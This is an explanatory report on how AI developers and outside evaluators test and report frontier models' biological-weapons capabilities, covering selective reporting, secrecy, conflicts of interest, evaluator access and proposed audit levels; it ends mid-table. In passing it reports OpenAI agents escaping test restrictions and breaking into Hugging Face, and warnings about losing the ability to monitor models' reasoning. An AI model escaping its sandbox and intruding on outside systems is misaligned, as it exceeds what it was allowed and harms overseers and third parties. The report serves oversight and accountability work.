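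The choice between reporting an average and a best score can matter more than the choice of checkpoint. On a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, close to Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.41. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81. Anthropic relied on the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That seems sensible for these questions, and Anthropic published both figures. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting both in most cases, because a single dangerous answer may matter even if the average is low.

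Companies can also choose which tests to report. A model exactly as good as experts would beat them on about five of ten tests by chance, and a company that published only the other five would make the model look weaker than the experts. Readers may notice if a test disappears between one card and the next, but a company can have good reasons for dropping one. Anthropic, for instance, had less need to repeat the acquisition trial once it was applying ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

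It isn't clear how often developers report biosecurity results selectively. McCaslin and colleagues cite criticism of companies for publishing only results from models with their safeguards on. They also cite companies that tested many variants of a model to do well on a general benchmark, or compared their own model with a competitor's outdated scores, and they warn that similar practices could spread to safety testing. Their most serious examples come from other industries. The drug company Merck, for instance, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Such cases are a reason to want safeguards against selective reporting, but they aren't evidence that AI companies are doing the same.

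The best protection is pre-registration, in which a developer commits before testing to which results would change its decision, either publicly or in a plan deposited with a government institute. A useful plan would also name the tests and the model checkpoint. The developer could still change its mind later, but it would have to explain why. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the Active Site laboratory trial, so readers can tell that the encouraging combined analysis came afterwards.

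### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. The rubric for the acquisition trial covers the key steps of acquiring a biological weapon, so publishing it could give an attacker a checklist. If developers listed the steps on which a model gives reliable advice, an attacker would know when to trust the model. Publishing testers' methods for getting around safeguards would directly help people misuse the model.

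The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes sorting information about biological evaluations into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. Information would move to a wider audience only with high confidence that sharing it won't create an information hazard or draw attention to a dangerous possibility (an "attention hazard"). This caution is reasonable because nobody can take back a dangerous detail once it is public. But it also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to publish, and a company could use it to justify withholding almost anything.

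Government bodies have taken a more open position. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends publishing an evaluation's purpose, methods, settings and limitations while withholding details that could enable misuse or invalidate the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the Canadian proposal "a case for maximum transparency". It mentions exceptions for sensitive weapons and cyber datasets and for methods of bypassing safeguards.

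Much of what is missing from system cards would be of no use to an attacker.

| Good reason to withhold | Safe to publish in most cases |
|---|---|
| The steps and fatal errors in a grading rubric | The range of scores, the number of graders and how often they agreed |
| Questions about dangerous agents or methods | The number and format of the questions, and one example with sensitive parts removed |
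| Techniques for getting around safeguards | Which safeguards were on, the tools and time allowed, and how hard testers tried |
| The steps of an attack on which the model helps most | The overall judgement and what evidence would have changed it |

Companies could also safely disclose which checkpoints they tested and how many times. Ho and Berg accept that companies have to keep some things secret, but they doubt that this explains all the omissions. For example, OpenAI didn't specify whether the people who red-teamed o3 for biological risks were experts. Companies may also leave out elicitation methods because the methods are commercially valuable, or omit details because they wrote the report in a hurry before a release.

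Example questions are a less clear case. Anthropic published none of its 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether they test recall of facts or the ability to plan. In 2024, OpenAI published a partly redacted example from a biological test, which suggests companies can show what a test is like without revealing anything dangerous. Publishing one question also adds little risk of contamination.

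Thresholds can be sensitive too. An attacker learns nothing useful from a general threshold such as 5×, but might learn from a threshold for one step of an attack which steps the company considers hardest. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for CBRN tests but shares its complete assessment with its outside testers. McCaslin and colleagues give credit for withheld details like these if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report.

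### How the companies compared in 2025

Ho and Berg's comparison of eight companies in June 2025 found large differences in how much they published.

| Company and model | Biological evaluations reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Ten, with more detail on each, including thresholds |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Four, without clear thresholds for each test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five, mostly multiple-choice, without clear thresholds for each test |
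| Meta, Llama 4 | Some, but with no details except that they included red-teaming |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek | None found |

xAI had written in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, but not whether it had used them. Reporting was also moving in different directions. Anthropic's account of its biological tests had grown from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages about 15 months later, while OpenAI's section for o3 was shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

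These differences made it hard to compare how dangerous different companies' models were. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how o4-mini would have done in a trial like Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed seven developers and found such a trial only at Anthropic, though OpenAI and Meta had run uplift trials on older models.

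Both comparisons are records of mid-2025. They don't show what Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek publish about their current models.

Three of STREAM's authors then scored the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the scorers counted 23 in all. For 16 of these, at least one card met the criterion fully or partly for at least one test. No card met the other seven.

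Reports on individual tests scored lower, because each company left out details that another included. OpenAI's report on its ProtocolQA test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for LAB-Bench, and Google's best was 5 of 19. For the same virology test, Google published confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

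Gemini's results look very different beside human scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it had improved somewhat. When the scorers added expert results from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and possibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is unfair on the virology test, as the scorers acknowledge, because the experts had taken the harder version. Even so, Google could have given readers a much better idea of the model's ability by including a few expert scores from published papers.

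The seven criteria that no card met include giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain what combination of results would have led to a different decision.

The scorers judged the cards against a standard they had helped write, and they accept that others might score some criteria differently. As a precaution, two of them scored most tests independently before all three settled disagreements, and they sent their findings to the companies for comment. They chose three of the most detailed cards available, so reporting across the industry was probably worse than these results suggest.

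### More recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) covers a model for biology research that only approved organisations can use. OpenAI describes six tests of chemical and biological risk and gives the size of most of them. It also reports that the model did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.5 on the virology test.

The card gives thresholds for two of the tests. OpenAI sets the threshold for predicting which proteins bind to a target at 50%, reasoning that errors build up over the many steps of a biological project, so a model becomes much more useful only when it usually gets each step right. To meet the threshold for designing DNA sequences, the model would have to beat a free program 80% of the time.

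In the GPT-5.6 card, also from 2026, those thresholds are 30% for protein binding, which is lower than in the Rosalind card, and 90% for DNA design, which is higher. GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen well short under either set, but a future model that scored 40% on protein binding would pass the GPT-5.6 card's threshold and fail the Rosalind card's. Readers would then need to know why OpenAI had chosen different numbers and whether the test had changed.

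Anthropic's newer cards compare models with each other. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos, which had not passed the thresholds, and concluded that Opus 5 was below them too. He finds this reasonable, though he thinks Opus 5 looks slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. Anthropic's September card covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, so readers also have to check which set of safeguards a result applies to.

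Comparing a new model with its predecessor saves time but can hide gradual change. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a company could keep concluding that nothing important has changed until the newest model is far more capable than the one it originally tested. McCaslin and colleagues warn about this "ratcheting" effect. Anthropic had raised the same concern in the Claude Opus 4 card, citing a "frog-boiling effect" as its reason for not treating similar scores on the creative biology questions as strong evidence of safety.

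## Conflicts of interest among developers and evaluators

A conflict of interest arises when someone who is supposed to judge fairly also stands to gain from a particular answer. A company that tests its own model for danger has one, because the result affects how soon it can sell the model and with what restrictions. The conflict exists even if the company judges fairly. MIT's policy for researchers (2017) treats a conflict as creating a possibility of bias, and requires the researcher to disclose the conflict so that the university can manage it. Proving bias takes more, such as evidence that a tester with no stake would have reached a different result.

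Nearly everyone who produces a biosecurity score has some stake in it, including many of the outside groups that check the developers' work.

### Why self-reported scores earn less trust

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations on all subjects cited in 75 system cards and classed 68% as internal. The remaining 166 or so came from outside groups, some of which receive money from developers whose models they help test.

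The argument for discounting the internal results has four premises:

1. The company gains or loses depending on the score.
2. Its staff make choices that can move the score.
3. Outsiders can rarely check those choices.
4. People in that position tend to favour themselves, often without meaning to.

There is good support for the premises that testing choices affect scores and that outsiders have trouble checking those choices. The choice of checkpoint, test harness or rule for scoring refusals can move a score by several points, and system cards often omit these details.

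A company can benefit from either a low or a high score on a biosecurity test. A worryingly high score can mean extra safeguards and a later release. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists benchmark scores among the factors that investors and other funders use to decide what to fund, and a model that outperforms virologists may look like a good investment.

Most of the evidence that a stake in the outcome distorts judgement comes from other industries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives pushed findings towards what managers wanted. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI companies.

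OpenAI and SecureBio both tested GPT-5.6 Sol on virology questions, which allows a small check for bias. OpenAI's score was slightly higher than SecureBio's, whereas a company trying to make its model look safe would have wanted a lower one. This is only one comparison, on the kind of test that outsiders can most easily repeat. Uplift trials leave more room for bias because outsiders usually have neither the rubric nor the participants' plans.

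The argument therefore justifies giving a self-reported score less weight, especially when nobody else could repeat the test. But a reader can't infer from the argument whether the score is wrong or, if it is, whether it is too high or too low.

### When a developer reports danger

People usually find a claim more believable when making it goes against the speaker's interests. By that reasoning, Anthropic deserves some credit for applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, because stricter filters can drive away biologists by blocking harmless questions. Reporting danger can also delay a release. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concerns about cyberattacks. A company whose model gets a dangerous biology score could reasonably fear a similar delay.

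Sceptics reply that warnings bring publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this accusation about Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes him calling "fear-based marketing" an effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a trusted few. Altman compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, so Altman has a conflict of interest too.

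A company can also gain influence over the rules by issuing warnings. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed two California laws on outside verification and auditing (CNBC, 2026), and an OpenAI executive told a sponsor of a federal bill that the company supported the bill's verification provision. The companies may be worried about the technology, or they may want rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals. Either motive would explain their support, so it is poor evidence about whether they reported a particular score honestly.

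A warning that a model is dangerous is stronger evidence when the company that tested it leans towards reassurance than when it leans towards alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. A neutral tester flags 16 of those 20 as dangerous, along with 8 of the 80 harmless models, so 67% of its warnings are correct. A tester that leans towards reassurance flags 8 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones, so 80% of its warnings are correct. A tester that leans towards alarm flags 18 dangerous models and 24 harmless ones, so 43% of its warnings are correct.

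| Tester | Chance of danger after a "dangerous" verdict | Chance of danger after a "safe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67% | 5% |
| Leans towards reassurance | 80% | 13% |
| Leans towards alarm | 43% | 3% |

A warning is most credible when it comes from a company that usually plays down danger. But that company's "safe" verdicts are the least reliable in the table, and those verdicts allow a release to go ahead. Nobody can say with confidence which row of the table describes a real company. The same company may be biased one way while lobbying and another way when a launch is near.

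Hashim concludes, in discussing GPT-5.5, that no developer should be the one to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Who pays the outside testers

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers still largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. If so, outside testing does not remove the developer's conflict of interest as it should. An outside group normally gets access because a developer has invited or hired it.

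SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and does others unpaid. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts funding that depends on the result. This stops a company from paying for a particular score, but the company can still choose a friendlier evaluator next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

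In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic. It said it would fund this itself because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

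Koivula and Tlaie use the collapse of the energy company Enron to show how a second line of business can compromise an auditor. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture would have more to lose from a damaging report on Anthropic than an evaluator with no other business with the company, though there is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding about the company.

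METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its published list of supporters includes more than a dozen sources, among them The Audacious Project, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Those figures aren't quite comparable, since a commitment may take years to arrive, but METR clearly has much more money than before.

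METR followed the same rule in its best-known investigation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the restrictions on a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to examine the incident, and METR says it took no payment for the work.

Few evaluators could raise that much from donors. Koivula and Tlaie call charitable support for the field unpredictable and insufficient. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in more established industries. Apollo would benefit from that, but its argument has merit, because if only groups with generous donors can afford to test models, the donors end up choosing the testers.

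### Access and confidentiality

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for models to test. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A company can end that relationship without breaking any contract or law.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access also makes it harder for them to negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For the first GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days of testing. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

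OpenAI's cooperation has still been substantial. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, where needed, a promise not to keep their data. It doesn't seem to have punished SecureBio for disclosing the short testing period, since SecureBio later got access to GPT-6.2 Astra and published its finding that an early version lacked refusals. But nobody knows how OpenAI would respond to a report that argued against a release.

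Confidentiality can keep a finding from the public even when the evaluator's judgment is independent. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that a chatbot he was testing had given him detailed help with a hypothetical biological attack, including steps he hadn't asked for. He thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were inadequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the wider findings by saying that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. SFist's summary of the article doesn't name the chatbot Relman tested or its maker, so readers can't compare his account with the company's published results. It is unclear whether a confidentiality agreement limited what he could say.

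METR's rules show that evaluators may give up some freedom to speak publicly in return for access. METR (2026) tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and to support any comment with public evidence. Staff may discuss specific published findings but are asked to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a particular capability. The people who have seen the most may therefore be unable to correct a misleading public claim.

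Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no editorial control over METR's first Frontier Risk Report, but each could approve which non-public evidence about itself METR disclosed. A company could therefore approve the reassuring evidence and block the rest, so the arrangement protects METR's conclusions better than its evidence. SecureBio deals with this by letting developers identify confidential business information but not remove unfavourable results. It also promises to tell readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

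### Shared staff, funders and beliefs

Few people can test a frontier model for danger, and many of them know each other. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks anyone with enough expertise will probably have had contact with AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives SecureBio as its example of a group that specialises in biological risk. Excluding everyone with a company connection could leave very few qualified biosecurity testers.

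Conflicts of interest can arise when people move between AI companies and evaluators, in either direction. Someone who leaves an AI company to become an evaluator may still own shares in it, since employees often have to wait before they can sell. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it, and the pay is tempting. Hashim notes in his piece on GPT-5.6 that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. He compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the "revolving door" between regulators and the industries they oversee.

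The September 2026 Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see advanced AI and engineered pandemics as grave threats. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies.

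Curi's main example was that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been close-knit and that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do.

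METR's reply about dates answers the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating his company. The investigator could still have known the appointment was coming, although nothing published suggests this. METR has disclosed other ties itself. NPR quotes it as saying that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

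Critics say that evaluators with ties to effective altruism will find danger because they expect it, and that those with company ties will overlook it. Some recent findings are hard to reconcile with a strong bias towards alarm. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, told NPR there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. In biology, a biosecurity charity helped fund the Active Site trial, yet the trial's main result was not alarming.

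Shared funders are a more serious concern because they can make separate groups less independent than they look. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few charitable, corporate and government sources fund outside evaluations more often than chance would explain. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, traces much AI safety funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

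Epoch AI lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The first came two months before Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's review of biosecurity tests. The review's conclusions were cautious, so there is no obvious sign that the money biased Ho and Berg towards alarm. But if one donor funds the people who write a test, those who run it and those who review it, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with different donors.

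### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three believe OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

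Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get IT to remove it.

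OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the dismissals, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

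The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information it says the researchers mishandled, so they can't publicly rebut the specific accusation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that the company's description could fit anything from a pretext to a firing it could hardly avoid. He adds that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers.

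Whoever is right, the dismissals may make outside testing harder. An evaluator relies on employees to explain which records exist, how to identify each checkpoint and what went wrong in an earlier run. If those employees think a conversation could get them fired, the evaluator may learn less even if it formally has full access. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

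### Government testers

A government tester doesn't need a developer's fees, but it may face pressure from politicians. The US centre that tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities is part of the Commerce Department. Formerly CAISI, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office, though the arrangement was informal.

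An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), cites a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information said that about six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre.

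Critics told AP that the White House might politicise decisions about risks such as biological weapons, or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. The administration wants the United States to lead in AI, so it has a reason to prefer reassuring results. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months.

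No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a CAISSI finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which prompted questions from Congress in August, so outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change. AP says the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Readers of the GPT-5.5 system card received this public body's findings as a summary by OpenAI, the company it had tested.

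### Ways to reduce the conflicts

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that doesn't depend on the result | A company paying for a particular score | The evaluator's hope of more work |
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | The ties themselves |
| A pooled fund | Dependence on one company's money | The whole industry's interest in lenient tests |
| Assignment by a third body | A company choosing a friendly evaluator | Pressure on the body that chooses |

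Evaluators can easily adopt disclosure and unconditional payment right away, as SecureBio has. Disclosure is most useful when readers can consult another evaluation. If the only qualified evaluator discloses ties to the developer, readers can discount its findings but have no others to rely on.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would collect money from the leading AI companies, then select and pay the evaluators itself. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate that contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would pay for about five laboratory trials like Active Site's. Evaluators would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

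With this change, an evaluator's next contract would no longer depend on pleasing the company. The industry would still provide the money, though, and companies could threaten to withdraw from a voluntary fund that financed damaging reports. Moving evaluators between companies would also be difficult in biosecurity until more groups can do the work.

Freedman's organisation wants the government to license evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing can exclude incompetent or compromised groups, but a company that may pick any licensed evaluator can still look for the most lenient one. Having a third body assign evaluators would prevent this. It would work best if evaluators also had a legal right to test, because an evaluator has little independence if the company can refuse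 it access, no matter who chose it. Kokotajlo also wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

Who licenses the evaluators also matters. Kalkar and colleagues describe one draft federal bill that would give most of the licensing to CAISSI and another bill that would give it to the Commerce Department. If CAISSI's staff answer informally to the White House, the same political pressure could reach the evaluators whose licences they control.

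## What an independent audit of a score would require

An independent audit is an outside check on whether a developer's claims are true, made against a stated standard and with access to non-public information. SecureBio produced a new measurement of GPT-5.5 when it ran VCT on the model. An auditor would instead start from OpenAI's own claim about the model and ask to see the records behind it.

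*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, describes in detail what an independent audit might involve. In the paper, "verification" means confirming a specific claim, and "evaluation" means measuring what a system or company does. Either one counts as an "assessment", while an "audit" does both and draws on non-public records. Some of the co-authors work at evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work or influence if audits became routine.

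### How an audit differs from other outside testing

| | Red-teaming | Third-party assessment | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Usually the developer, which asks specialists to attack particular safeguards | The developer and the assessor, by negotiation | The auditor, guided by a published standard |
| What the developer opens | The model | The model, sometimes without safeguards, and selected documents | The model, test logs, training records, decision records and staff |
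| Who controls publication | The developer | Whoever the contract says, often with the developer's approval | The auditor, with limited redactions |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an exercise that had some features of an audit, although OpenAI decided what the outside reviewers saw. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to find out what an attacker could do with it. Few outside groups could have repeated such an expensive experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. It changed the procedure in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

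An audit also needs a standard to check against. A developer's own safety policy can serve as one, since it sets out what the developer promised to do at each capability threshold. An auditor could check the reporting against McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard, although STREAM can't show whether the details in a system card are true. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing does not yet have generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough to use.

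### Four levels of assurance

A company could call itself audited after either a three-week test or a multi-year inspection, but the two would justify very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, control over its filters, some documents and interviews | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
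| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training data and test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
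| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't call this an audit. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability.

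At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to catch a company publishing only its favourable results. An AAL-1 audit would therefore do little to settle the suspicion that a company picked its most favourable biosecurity score from several.

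The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the higher levels might be ready in 2027 if someone invested heavily in the methods. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

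### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale for what evaluators can see, which covers access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. They are mainly concerned with false negatives, in which testers miss a model's dangerous ability.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can question the model and read its answers and reasoning. They can use helpful-only versions and turn off the filters. They also learn in general terms what the training data covered, including any dual-use topics. AL2 lets them train the model further on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word, which yields a more precise estimate of ability from fewer runs. AL3 gives them access to the model's internal workings, a detailed breakdown of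 the training data and full records of the company's own tests.

Charnock and colleagues want at least 20 business days for the first two levels and longer for the third. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. With so little time, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Extra access of one kind doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, even an evaluator who has the full training data may find it very hard to detect a hidden behaviour trained into a model just by asking it questions.

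This scale matches the assurance levels only roughly. Brundage and colleagues include samples of training data and test logs at AAL-2, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve detailed data access and full test records for AL3. An evaluator with AL2 access could measure a model's ability very well and still be unable to tell whether the company had trained on the test or published its lowest score. Better access to the model does little to resolve those suspicions, because they concern the company's records.

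Charnock and colleagues believe that companies could offer AL2 access today without serious security risks. An audit of a biosecurity score might work better with AL1 access to the model, which includes the helpful-only version, and the test records from AL3.

### What evaluators and developers propose

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. SecureBio belongs to the forum and helped write the standard, which covers access, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods, clear reporting and the protection of sensitive information. When SecureBio applies it to biology, it lists which model versions it had for each test and says publicly if its access was too limited to judge a risk. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's summary of SecureBio's findings. It also reserves the right to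 decline a test if there isn't enough protection against harmful use.

Meeting AEF-1 makes an outside test more trustworthy but doesn't necessarily make it an audit. A company could cooperate fully with SecureBio while its own published score contained a mistake that nobody had looked for.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developers' joint guidance, is more modest. It says that outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test the model with their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation is the closest of these to auditing. Outsiders might rerun tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing or examine the reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety. The guidance describes reruns as especially useful when a score is close to a threshold. It doesn't cover broader auditing.

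OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether a test supports the claim based on it. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest realistic setup. To compare models, they should give every model the same tasks, scoring and budget. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack they can reasonably expect from the relevant kind of attacker. By this reasoning, a score from a standard setup for comparing models is poor evidence that any of them is below a danger threshold.

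The proposals differ most on access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want enough access to satisfy a sceptical outsider. The Forum's rule limits leaks but is hard to apply in an audit, because nobody knows in advance which records will reveal a problem. If the company decides what is necessary, it can withhold the records most likely to embarrass it.

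They also disagree about who counts as independent. The Forum says that a company's own staff can carry out some open-ended assessments if they are separate enough from the team that did the original testing. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

The dispute over methods is smaller. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in its Codex harness. Under AEF-1, evaluators choose their own methods. An evaluator could satisfy both by running Codex as a baseline and then trying other setups.

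### An invented audit

Suppose a company writes in its system card that a new model "scored below our biology threshold". The model wrote answers to 300 questions on practical biology, and a second model graded them. The company has promised stricter safeguards if a model scores 60% or higher, and the new model got 162 answers right, a score of 54%. The company, audit and scores are hypothetical.

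| Step | Doubt it answers | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
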